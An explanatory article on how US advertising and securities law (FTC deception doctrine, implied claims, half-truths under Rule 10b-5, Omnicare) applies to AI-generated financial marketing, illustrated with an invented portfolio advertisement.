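# AI-Generated Marketing in Financial Services and the Law of Implied Claims

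## How financial marketing is regulated and where generative AI enters it

AI-generated marketing in financial services is promotional text that a firm produces with software built on a language model. It may be an advertisement for a fund, an email to a client or a chatbot's reply to a question about a loan. In the United States, the law that governs such text is mostly older than the technology. It holds a firm responsible for express claims, which an advertisement states directly. It also holds the firm responsible for implied claims, which reasonable readers infer from the advertisement, so an advertisement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

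Regulators have particular reason to police how financial products are sold, as well as the products themselves. Buyers usually cannot test a fund or a mortgage beforehand, and may learn only years later what its fees and risks amount to, so they often rely heavily on the advertisement.

### Who may sell what, and who polices the selling

No single agency oversees financial advertising. *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023) describes a fragmented system that grew piecemeal, mostly in response to financial crises, with federal and state regulators working side by side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), jurisdiction usually depends on the kind of charter a firm holds rather than on its activities. Two firms that do much the same thing can therefore answer to different regulators, so assessing a doubtful advertisement starts with identifying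 what kind of firm published it.

An investment adviser gives advice about securities, such as stocks, bonds and fund shares, for pay, and often manages the client's portfolio for a yearly percentage of its value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, regulates the larger advisers. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Registration* defines a large adviser as one with more than $100 million under management. Smaller firms generally register with a state. One exception, according to FINRA's *Investment Advisers*, is an internet adviser, which gives its advice through a website or app and may register with the SEC without reaching $100 million. This exception matters here because a firm that operates entirely through software has an obvious use for generative AI. At the end of 2025 there were 16,544 SEC-registered advisers with 73.7 million clients,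 according to InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026). The SEC's main rule on their advertisements is the Marketing Rule.

A broker-dealer buys and sells securities, either for customers (as a broker) or for its own account (as a dealer). It registers with the SEC and, if it does business with the public, generally must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for its member firms, examines them and can fine or expel them. The SEC oversees FINRA and approves its rules, including Rule 2210 on communications with the public. In 2025, FINRA counted 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives, the people licensed to deal with customers on a firm's behalf. Many companies are both advisers and broker-dealers, and the same employee may act in both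 roles on the same day, with different advertising rules for each.

Loans and bank accounts belong to another set of agencies. The Congressional Research Service assigns each kind of deposit-taking institution a primary federal regulator:

| Institution | Primary federal regulator |
|---|---|
| National banks and federally chartered thrifts (savings associations) | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency |
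| State banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | Federal Reserve |
| Other state banks and state-chartered thrifts | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation |
| Federally chartered or federally insured credit unions | National Credit Union Administration |

Congress added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010. It writes consumer-protection rules for all banks and supervises those with more than $10 billion in assets. It also oversees non-bank mortgage companies, private student lenders and payday lenders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It can take action against non-bank lenders and fintechs (technology companies that sell financial services), but not against banks. The states license many lenders, enforce their own consumer-protection laws through their attorneys general, and handle most insurance regulation.

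The effect of these powers depends on how actively the agencies use them, and the CFPB has cut back sharply. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reports that the Bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases after announcing new priorities in 2025 and 2026. It has since opened one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 in earlier years. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, and litigation is holding up a plan to cut the workforce by 67%. The Bureau says it wants to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its statutory authority. It has also withdrawn from joint enforcement with the states, while proposing to leave more institutions to them. GAO could not determine which institutions, because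 the Bureau has not defined how much state authority is enough.

Misleading loan advertisements are still unlawful, but all of this makes a federal case over one less likely. Whether a state takes action will vary by state.

Investment advisers seem to be in a different position. The Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026), which the trade body ran with two compliance consultancies, asked compliance staff at 411 adviser firms about their dealings with the SEC. Advertising and marketing was the most common focus of recent SEC examinations, at 57%. The ranking of topics had barely changed under the agency's new leadership.

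### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set the probabilities by training the model on enormous amounts of writing, then on examples of good answers and ratings of its own answers. Hauptman (2024), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Investment Markets*, notes that the training data can include everything on the internet, reliable or not.

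If a marketing employee asks such a model for a sentence about a fund's performance last year, the model will tend to write one like those in fund advertisements, with a percentage in it. If the employee has supplied the right figure, the model will probably use it. Otherwise, the model may ask for it, leave a gap or insert a plausible number, and a sentence with an invented number reads as smoothly as a true one. The basic procedure does not check the sentence against the fund's accounts, so a firm must add that step if it wants one.

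The resulting errors are usually called hallucinations. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 guidance to member firms, defines them as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. Invented numbers are the most obvious errors in marketing copy, but a model can also mislead by writing a true sentence that omits the fact the reader most needs. The randomness also makes copy harder to approve. ACA Group's *2025 AI Benchmarking Report* (2025) notes that an AI tool can give two different answers to the same question, so a reviewer's approval of one answer does not cover the next.

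### Four places where AI enters financial marketing

FINRA (2025) sorts its member firms' uses of generative AI into fourteen types. Three relate to selling, but most, such as coding, translation and searching databases, have little to do with it. AI is also connected to marketing when it is the subject of an advertisement, whoever wrote it. The list omits this fourth connection because it covers only uses of AI.

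**Drafting copy for staff.** An employee asks a model for a brochure, web page or client letter, then edits and publishes the result. FINRA's category of content generation and drafting expressly includes marketing materials. A person at least nominally reviews the model's output, and the firm can check a fixed text before anyone outside sees it.

**Tailoring messages to individuals.** Firms used AI to choose their audience before they used it to write. Hauptman describes tools that predict which people are likely to want a product, or to be profitable to the firm, and that select content likely to appeal to them. These tools use predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from past data. Generative AI can also write a separate message for each person. One advertisement can become fifty thousand slightly different ones, far more than a compliance department could read. The choice of recipient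 also matters, because a sentence that is fair to an experienced investor may mislead a newly retired one.

**Answering customers by chatbot.** Typically, no employee sees a chatbot's reply before the customer does. Hauptman names Schwab Assistant, Fidelity Assistant and Bank of America's Erica as examples of financial chatbots and virtual assistants. Some chatbots are not generative, because they only select from answers that employees wrote in advance. When a language model composes the reply, the exact wording does not exist until the customer asks. A question about a savings account can turn into a sales conversation within a line or two, and it is hard to say in advance where service stops and marketing starts.

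A firm **advertises a product as AI-powered** when it offers AI as a reason to buy, even if a human wrote the advertisement and the product contains no language model. Hauptman's examples of AI in investing include a fund named the Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF and an adviser, Magnifi, that in 2024 likened its service to a "co-pilot for your investing". He cites them as uses of AI and does not accuse either of deception. Exaggerating or inventing a firm's use of AI is called AI washing.

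These uses are becoming harder to separate. FINRA now warns its members about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without predefined rules and may act without a human approving each step. An agent that chose clients, wrote to each of them and answered their replies would be both tailoring messages and chatting with clients. Where the older rules depend on someone reading an advertisement before it goes out, a firm using such an agent would have to decide who reads the agent's messages.

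### How widely firms use these tools

The broadest recent figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Among the 352 financial firms it surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 64% were piloting or using AI for marketing and personalised engagement, 67% for sales and outreach, and 73% for customer support. These figures cover AI of every kind, including older predictive models, and combine pilots with finished systems. Only 16% of the firms operate in North America. Participation was voluntary, and the Centre acknowledges that firms keener on AI may have been more likely to respond.

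American investment advisers look more cautious. In the 2026 survey by the Investment Adviser Association and its partners, 80% of firms had formally adopted AI tools, but 70% confined them to internal use and only 10% allowed client-facing or other external uses, according to InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (2026). Another 18% were still exploring AI and 2% had banned it outright. In ACA Group's September 2025 survey, 60% of firms used AI only internally and 11% used it both internally and externally. The two samples differ, so small changes between them mean little, but nearly all of the apparent growth is in internal use.

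The 10% figure is better read as the share of firms that let AI deal with clients directly. It does not show that AI-written text rarely reaches clients, because InvestmentNews gives drafting communications as an example of internal use. A letter that a model drafts and an employee skims before sending it to a client therefore counts as internal. No figure in these surveys measures how much of what clients read began as a model's draft.

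The contrast with the 73% for customer support probably reflects the kinds of firm surveyed more than any disagreement about the technology. The Cambridge sample contains many fintechs, and 82% of those use or pilot AI in customer support, compared with 67% of traditional institutions. Retail banks and payment companies receive many routine questions, while an adviser with a few hundred wealthy clients would benefit less from a chatbot and could lose more from a bad answer. Among broker-dealers, too, generative AI has a more common use than marketing. FINRA reports that its members use it most to summarise documents and extract information from them.

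### The Northlake advertisement

The rules are easier to follow with a single piece of copy in view. Take an advertisement by an invented firm, Northlake, for one of its portfolios:

> Meet the Northlake AI Portfolio. It draws on millions of data points and gained 18% last year. Our clients sleep better.

The facts behind it, also invented, are as follows.

- The 18% is the gain before fees. Northlake takes a fee of 1.5% from the portfolio's value at the end of the year. A client who began with $10,000 had $11,800 before the fee, paid $177 and kept $11,623. The net gain is 1.18 × 0.985 − 1, or 16.2%.
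- Northlake ran five portfolios last year. The AI Portfolio did best, and the average gain across the five was 6% after fees.
- At one point during the year the AI Portfolio stood 22% below its earlier peak.
- The "AI" is a sentiment score, a number that rates the tone of written text as positive or negative. Northlake buys the score from another company, and it has never changed a trade.

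## Implied claims and the net impression of an advertisement

Whether the Northlake advertisement misleads depends on what it claims. Its three sentences state little outright, and most of what could mislead an investor is implied. American law developed its method for reading such text largely in cases about food, medicines and household goods. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and has spent decades explaining what "deceptive" means. Securities regulators have their own rules, including a separate doctrine of half-truths, but the FTC's account of deception is the most general.

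### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress, treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.

Because the test is whether an advertisement is likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to produce anyone who was actually fooled. It also does not have to prove intent, at least when it seeks only an order to stop the advertising. Judge Srinivasan (2015) wrote in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* that, in that situation, the Act makes no exception for people who unwittingly spread false advertising. A firm whose generative system produced a misleading line could not escape such an order by showing that no employee intended to mislead.

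An advertisement can also mislead by leaving something out. In one of the FTC's examples, a dealer sells a nearly new car at close to list price without disclosing its hard previous use. Buyers will assume that nothing in the car's past has much reduced its value, so the dealer's silence is deceptive. In its later statement on food advertising, the FTC added that silence is not deceptive where the circumstances give it no particular meaning. The agency now stresses this limit. Its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, written in late 2026 in support of oil companies that the District of Columbia is suing over their advertising, argues that a plaintiff must identify an express or implied misrepresentation and cannot rely on a "pure omission".

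The consumer in the test is a reasonable member of the audience the seller is addressing. If a company sells a cure to the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary terminally ill person would understand the advertisement. If the audience is doctors, the FTC takes their medical knowledge into account. The standard can therefore change with the audience when a firm tailors its messages. An advertisement is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable readers, even if most understand it correctly.

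### How to find a claim that no sentence makes

In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Flaum (1992) illustrated the difference between express and implied claims with a car that gets 10 miles to the gallon. One advertisement states that it gets 30. Another names the car the "Miser", shows it passing one petrol station after another and describes it as inexpensive to run. Both are deceptive, the first expressly and the second by implication.

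The case concerned Kraft's processed cheese slices. Kraft made each slice from five ounces of milk, but about 30% of the milk's calcium was lost in processing. Its television commercials in the mid-1980s told mothers that imitation slices contained hardly any milk, and that Kraft "has five ounces per slice", "so" their daughters' bones got the calcium they needed. The commercials showed milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark. The FTC found two false implied claims: that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that it had more calcium than most imitation slices, which had about the same amount.

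The commissioners found these claims by examining the commercials themselves, which lawyers call reading a claim from the face of an advertisement. They pointed to the word "has", the repetition of the precise amount, the "so" that tied milk to calcium, and the picture of the glass. The FTC considers the whole document, how its phrases are arranged, and the nature of the claim and of the transaction. In an earlier case, it objected to a Listerine label that placed a line about killing germs by the million directly before a line about colds and sore throats, because the placement implied that killing germs would prevent or cure colds.

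The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, or, in a phrase it borrows from a court, by "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Format contributes to that impression. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) treats an advertisement made to look like a news story or an independent review as deceptive if it misleads people about its source. A bank's chatbot might raise a similar problem if it recommends the bank's own fund in the same tone it has just used to explain the opening hours, since the customer may mistake a sales message for neutral help.

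It is less settled how much material counts toward a single net impression. The 1983 statement considers an entire "transaction, or course of dealing". In its 2026 brief, the FTC argues that the net impression covers the representations a consumer sees together, and that a plaintiff may not combine a company's messages from many years. Under either view, a single chatbot conversation would probably be judged as a whole.

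When FTC commissioners cannot tell with confidence what an advertisement conveys, they turn to extrinsic evidence: expert opinion, consumers' testimony, surveys, and copy tests, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what it told them. In one case, a seller in Alaska offered unmarked craft goods, and the agency's lawyers argued that buyers would assume native Alaskans had made them by hand. The commissioners could not infer that belief from the goods themselves and dismissed the complaint for lack of extrinsic evidence. Andrews and Maronick (1995) note that the Commission often gives such evidence substantial weight in implied-claim cases, even though the law does not strictly require it.

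An advertisement often has more than one reasonable meaning. If one of them is false, the seller is liable for it, even if the main message is accurate. The FTC also presumes that any meaning the seller intended is reasonable.

### Which claims are material

A false claim is deceptive in law only if it is material, meaning that it concerns something buyers care about. The FTC presumes materiality for every express claim and for every implied claim that the seller meant to make. It also presumes that omitted information is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it. The presumption usually covers claims about health, safety or the central characteristics of a product, such as its cost. The seller can try to rebut the presumption. For other implied claims, the agency may need evidence of materiality, such as a survey or a higher price for the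 product with the advertised feature.

Kraft accepted that buyers cared about calcium, since 71% of people in its own surveys had rated it extremely or very important. But it argued that the FTC had to show that they cared about the difference between 70% and 100% of the calcium in the milk, and in another Kraft survey only 1.7% said they would stop buying if they knew about it. The court rejected this argument because an overstatement of this size was nutritionally significant and expert witnesses agreed that consumers would prefer the slice with more calcium.

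Kraft's own conduct also counted against it. A television network, Kraft's advertising agency and a consumer group had raised concerns about the advertisements, and a Kraft executive had recommended keeping the copy because sales were growing. The FTC inferred that Kraft believed the claim was helping to sell cheese.

Northlake could try the same defence by arguing that few clients would leave over the difference between a gain of 18% and one of 16.2%. This argument looks weak after *Kraft*, especially as the difference consists entirely of cost.

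### Puffery, opinion and foolish readings

Some statements fall outside the test because reasonable people do not rely on them. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration, claims about taste or feel, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. An opinion becomes actionable if the speaker does not hold it, misstates its basis, or words it so that readers reasonably take it as fact.

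A seller is not responsible for every misunderstanding of an advertisement. In 1963 the FTC observed, in a passage it still relies on, that a few people may believe all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. A baker elsewhere does not deceive anyone by using the name, because the people who misread it are too few and too unrepresentative to count.

Context can turn puffery into a claim. A seller of television antennas called its product an "electronic miracle" and argued that the phrase was only exaggeration. The Commission agreed that people use "miracle" loosely, but concluded that, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe that this antenna was better than others. Because the effect of such a word depends on the sentences around it, a list of permitted adjectives would be of limited use to a firm screening a generative system's copy.

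### When a qualification works

Advertisers accused of deception often point to a correction somewhere on the page. The FTC asks whether readers would notice it and whether it would change what they believed. Accurate body text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Fine print is more likely to be enough for a minor qualification. In a case about microwave ovens, the FTC accepted a fine-print note that the technicians in a survey serviced the advertiser's brand and at least one other. It rejected an equally small note that the survey had covered only agencies authorised by the advertiser, because that fact undermined the headline.

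Kraft also tried this. It changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" and later added a line saying that a slice had 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The administrative law judge, who hears such cases first within the agency, found the changes too confusing and inconspicuous to remove the impression. In a related point about advertisements for TurboTax, a tax program, the consumer group Public Citizen said that a website address in an advertisement does not put the website's information in front of the reader.

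Between 2003 and 2010, the seller of POM pomegranate juice cited medical studies on heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction in its advertisements. A 2010 magazine advertisement mentioned $34 million of research and described individual studies as "preliminary" or their results as "promising". The FTC decided that these words did not change the net impression, because the advertisement went on to report the results in wholly positive terms and "promising" was itself praise. The appeals court accepted this. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed the net impression.

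In one small study, ten patients drank POM's juice, and an indicator of arterial plaque fell by up to 30%. Two later, larger studies, of 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference from a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure and left out the larger studies, much as Northlake advertises only the best of its five portfolios.

### Evidence before publication

An advertiser must have evidence for its factual claims when it publishes them. The FTC (1984) reasons that an objective claim carries an implied claim that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. If the advertiser has none, the advertisement is deceptive even if the original claim later turns out to be true. The agency may decide not to sue, or may seek a narrower order, because of proof that arrives afterwards, but the violation remains.

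The amount of evidence a firm needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of finding out, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A performance figure seems to require a lot of evidence, since a firm can check it cheaply against its own accounts and an investor may risk savings on it. If the advertisement indicates a particular level of proof, as in "studies show", the firm must have that level. In the terms used by the FTC and the courts, an *establishment claim* is a claim that science has proved a product's effect, and an *efficacy claim* is a claim simply that the product works. The FTC found that 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items made efficacy claims and that 34 of those also made establishment claims. It required at least one randomised, controlled human trial for both kinds of claim in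 this case, and the court upheld that requirement.

The duty to substantiate claims extends to implied ones, but a firm is unlikely to collect evidence for a claim it does not think it is making. The FTC concedes this but expects firms to be aware of the reasonable readings of their own copy. Before a firm publishes a model's draft, someone therefore has to list those readings as well as check the figures. The SEC has its own substantiation rule for investment advisers.

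### Do regulators invent the claims they punish?

Advertisers have long complained that this method lets officials read in claims that nobody made and then demand proof of them. Kraft argued that the law should require outside evidence for every implied claim. It said the commissioners were lawyers with little experience of advertising, who already knew from the complaint which claim to look for in each commercial. A company could still lose even if its own careful survey found no implied claim.

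The complaint can also be made on constitutional grounds, because the First Amendment protects truthful commercial speech. If advertisers cannot predict what the FTC will find, they may replace factual comparisons, which help buyers most, with appealing generalities. Judge Manion, who agreed with the result in *Kraft*, also worried that advertisers might end up saying "little or nothing" about their products. In its request for a rehearing, POM Wonderful (2015) objected that the FTC was claiming power to ban an advertisement because some consumers might infer something far broader from it. It argued that courts should decide afresh whether speech is misleading, because a censor should not set the limits of its own authority. The court refused to rehear the case.

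In *Kraft* the court replied that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the FTC may rely on its own reading only where a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". On the constitutional point, the court relied on *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they would still owe costs, and most laypeople do not know the difference. The Supreme Court held that a state needs no survey to recognise such an obvious deception, and misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. The judges in *POM* agreed on the last point, but they struck down part of the FTC's remedy on free-speech grounds because the agency had not justified requiring two randomised trials, rather than one, before POM could make any disease claim.

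These replies are convincing for conspicuous claims but less so for claims in the middle of the scale, where the FTC's administrative law judges and commissioners have disagreed. In *Kraft*, the judge found the comparison with imitation slices in a second set of advertisements, but the commissioners did not. In *POM*, the judge found implied disease claims in 19 items, while four of the five commissioners found false or misleading claims in 36. The court largely avoided resolving that difference because the FTC had said the 19 items were enough to support its order. Flaum himself conceded that there was a compelling policy argument for normally requiring outside evidence. *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising* (Stolle, 1995) proposed that the agency settle the matter by issuing an interpretive rule.

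The FTC won both cases partly because the judges deferred to it, asking only whether substantial evidence supported its findings. That advantage is now in doubt. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026) that the Constitution requires a federal court, not the agency's own judge, to try claims of deceptive advertising. The FTC had found that Intuit's "free" TurboTax advertisements were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers, because most taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. The court threw out the FTC's order without deciding whether the advertisements were deceptive.

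The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the FTC Act lets a company appeal in any circuit where it used the challenged practice, so most national advertisers could choose that court. If the FTC has to sue in federal district court, it will probably need consumer surveys more often, though the definition of deception stays the same.

### When a competitor sues

A rival firm can bring its own case under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which also covers false advertising. If the advertisement is literally false, the rival usually does not have to show how consumers understood it. If it is literally true but misleading, courts generally want outside proof that consumers took the false message from it, normally a survey, though not every court insists on one. The judges in *Kraft* attributed this difference from FTC cases to the agency's greater experience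 with advertising. Nikolaidis (2026), in *Literally False or Merely Misleading*, stresses that such a verdict decides whether the party with the burden of proof met it on the record that party chose to build, and is not a scientific finding.

Suppose a rival claims that the line "Our clients sleep better" implies that the Northlake portfolio carries little risk. The rival's expert shows the advertisement to 100 investors and asks what, if anything, it conveys about risk. Forty answer that the risk is low. These answers alone do not prove much, because some people guess, some take a hint from the question, and some already assume that any professionally managed portfolio is safe.

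The expert therefore needs a control group of another 100 investors, assigned at random, who see the same advertisement without its last sentence. If 15 of them answer "low risk", compared with 40 in the first group, the estimated effect of the sentence is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. Because the groups are small, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, which gives a range of 13 to 37 points.

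The result depends heavily on the control. If the control also leaves out the 18%, nobody can tell which change made the difference. If it replaces the last sentence with "Our clients feel secure", it may carry the same message and hide the effect. The wording of the questions matters too, and the FTC discounted one of Kraft's surveys partly because it offered people too few possible answers. Surveys also suit a fixed text better than the output of a generative system. A firm that sends fifty thousand versions of an email can test a sample, but the misleading wording may be in a version it didn't test.

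### What the Northlake advertisement claims

The SEC would be the main regulator of an adviser like Northlake, but the FTC's method is a good way to identify the adviser's claims. The table shows how clearly each claim comes across and how it compares with the facts.

| What a reader may take from the advertisement | How it arises | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| The portfolio gained 18% last year | Express | True before fees |
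| It draws on millions of data points | Express | Doubtful, because the purchased sentiment score never changed a trade |
| Clients sleep better | Express, if it is a factual claim at all | No known evidence |
| A client's money grew by 18% | Implied, clear | False; it grew by 16.2% |
| AI helped to produce the gain | Implied, clear | False |
| The portfolio may do about as well again | Implied, fairly clear | One year's gain is poor evidence for this |
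| The portfolio is steady or low in risk | Implied, uncertain | False; it once stood 22% below its earlier peak |
| The gain is typical of Northlake's portfolios | Implied, weak | False; the average was 6% after fees |

Each factual claim also carries the implied assurance that Northlake has a reasonable basis for it.

The implied link between AI and the gain resembles the one between milk and calcium in *Kraft*. The portfolio has "AI" in its name, and the advertisement joins the data points to the 18% with "and". No sentence states that AI caused the gain, but few readers would think the firm put them together by accident. The claim about typical results is weaker because the advertisement names one portfolio, and a careful reader would not expect it to represent the other four. A regulator might do better to argue that omitting the other four makes the 18% itself misleading.

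"Our clients sleep better" is the hardest line to judge. Read alone, it looks like puffery, because nobody expects an investment firm to measure sleep and "better" has no stated comparison. In its 2026 brief, the FTC calls corporate reputation and brand identity advertisements "classic" puffery, so the present Commission might well not challenge the sentence.

But investors commonly say they can sleep at night when they mean that they can live with the risk. The sentence also follows a large gain, where a cautious reader might wonder about losses. A recently retired person could easily take it to mean that the portfolio earned 18% without alarming swings, which is false. Under the FTC's reasoning about the "electronic miracle", the surrounding claims can give a vague phrase a definite meaning.

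The low-risk reading is reasonable, but it is probably not clear enough for a regulator to rely on the text alone. A survey like the one above could settle the question, as could evidence of what Northlake intended. If an employee had asked the model for a line to reassure clients who worry about losses, the saved prompt would be evidence that the firm intended the low-risk message. The FTC would then presume that the reading was both reasonable and material.

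If Northlake added the disclaimer "past performance does not guarantee future results", it would apply only to the implied claim about future gains. It would not change what the advertisement implies about the fee, the role of AI, the other four portfolios or the 22% fall.

The disclaimer may do little to correct even the impression about future gains. The FTC warns that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message, and gives the example of Listerine, whose advertisements admitted that the product would not absolutely prevent colds but promised fewer of them. The admission did not correct that false promise. Similarly, a reader can accept that another 18% gain is not guaranteed and still think it likely.

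A correction works better when it replaces the false belief with the missing fact. The judges in *Kraft* suggested that the company could state that each slice had as much calcium as 3.5 ounces of milk. Northlake could state the gain after fees, the average for all five portfolios and the size of the fall during the year. It would also have to drop the data points and take "AI" out of the name, because disclosing fees and losses would not correct the impression that AI chose the investments.

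## Half-truths, opinions and fault in securities law

Unlike the FTC, which starts with what readers take from the whole advertisement, courts in securities fraud cases usually start with a particular statement and ask what the speaker left out. The main securities fraud provision is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Paragraph (b) forbids making untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, and omitting material facts needed to keep the speaker's statements from being misleading.

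A statement that breaks the second part is a half-truth. *What Is a Misleading Statement or Omission Under Rule 10b-5?* (Jacobs, 1973) gives the example of a company that reports a rise in the value of its inventory without saying that it had revalued the goods arbitrarily. Northlake's 18% is also a half-truth, because the advertisement leaves out the fee.

### Half-truth or silence

The leading case on the difference between a half-truth and silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor,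 argued that an SEC regulation required Macquarie to disclose such known trends and that failing to do so was enough for a fraud claim.

The justices unanimously rejected that view. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it. An investor suing under paragraph (b) must therefore identify a statement that the missing fact makes misleading, even if another rule required the company to disclose that fact.

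Northlake's fee is easy to tie to the 18%, and the 22% fall is easy to tie to "Our clients sleep better". An investor could try to tie the other four portfolios to the 18% too, but Northlake would call their absence a pure omission. The Court gave little help with such disputes. It declined to decide what counts as a statement, when a statement is a half-truth, or whether paragraphs (a) and (c) of the rule, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices, reach pure omissions.

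*Macquarie* also offers an adviser little protection against the SEC. Advisers owe their clients full and fair disclosure of material facts. In *SEC v. Navellier & Associates, Inc.* (2024), the First Circuit read Section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act, the main anti-fraud provision for advisers, as covering failures to disclose as well as affirmative fraud.

Half-truths overlap with the implied claims of consumer law. A lawyer could describe the missing fee as a half-truth about the 18%, or as a false implied claim that clients' money grew by 18%. An implied claim can come from a picture or a product's name, whereas a half-truth needs a statement and a missing fact. But Jacobs defines a misrepresentation under Rule 10b-5 as a statement that gives a reasonable investor a false impression, and notes that people can also deceive through conduct, so putting "AI" in the portfolio's name is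 not obviously safe.

Whose reading counts may matter more. The FTC need only show that a claim misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In a 1968 case that Jacobs discusses, the Second Circuit asked whether a reasonable investor exercising due care would have been misled. A misleading reading shared by a fifth of clients might be enough for the FTC but not for a securities fraud suit.

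Jacobs also found that courts were more forgiving of short, informal statements prepared under time pressure than of formal filings, partly to avoid discouraging companies from speaking. Courts might extend this leniency to a live chatbot reply, but they have less reason to extend it to an advertisement that the firm had time to check.

### What an opinion implies about its basis

Securities law still applies to a statement that begins with "we believe." Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued the company over payments from drug makers. Investors then sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements, the documents companies file before selling securities to the public.

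The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015). The speaker can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Kagan reasoned that investors may take an opinion to convey facts about how the speaker formed it, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, readers may assume it asked a lawyer. In a passage reproduced by Courthouse News, Kagan described phrases like "we believe" as "magic words" that "can preface nearly any conclusion".

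Justice Scalia worried that this would in effect force companies to investigate before giving any opinion, as Akin Gump's *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements* explains. The majority answered that context limits what readers expect. Readers assume more inquiry behind a registration statement than behind an offhand remark, and they know that an opinion may rest on conflicting evidence. An advertisement probably falls between a registration statement and an offhand remark.

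Section 11 makes the issuing company liable regardless of its state of mind, so *Omnicare* did not decide how much fault an opinion requires elsewhere. The Second and Ninth Circuits have applied *Omnicare*'s account of what opinions imply to Rule 10b-5, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the case in *Macquarie* for the principle that "literal accuracy is not enough". A plaintiff under Rule 10b-5 must still prove scienter.

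Suppose a generative system writes to a client, "We believe this portfolio suits people close to retirement", and nobody at Northlake has considered whether it does. It is unclear how a court would apply the test of sincerity to a stated belief that no one held. The argument from omitted facts looks simpler, because a client would reasonably assume that somebody at the firm had compared the portfolio's risks with a retired person's needs, when nobody had.

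### Materiality and puffery

An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important to an investment decision. The test does not depend on whether any particular client relied on the statement. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the SEC ordinarily has to prove materiality.

*Navellier* shows how the test works for a performance record. The firm sold AlphaSector, an investment strategy it licensed from F-Squared. It stated in its marketing materials that investors' money had followed the strategy since 2001 and that the returns were "not back-tested". In fact, F-Squared had not created the strategy until late 2008, and the earlier returns came from applying it to old market data. Navellier argued that old returns mattered little and that clients stayed because of the results they actually received. The First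 Circuit held that the difference between real and back-tested returns was so obviously important that no jury was needed, since back-testing benefits from hindsight and is open to manipulation. It also noted that the SEC had warned the firm about similar disclosures three times and that its chief executive plainly thought the point important.

The importance of other omissions is less clear. In April 2025 the same court vacated a judgment of more than $93 million against Commonwealth, which was both an adviser and a broker-dealer. The SEC had accused it of inadequately disclosing that it received a share of a clearing broker's revenue from fund sales. According to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *First Circuit Holds Materiality of Omissions From Certain Conflicts Disclosures*, the judges left the importance of the omissions to a jury. A jury might also have to decide whether omitting Northlake's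 fee mattered. The 22% fall would be harder to dismiss as unimportant, especially in copy aimed at nervous investors.

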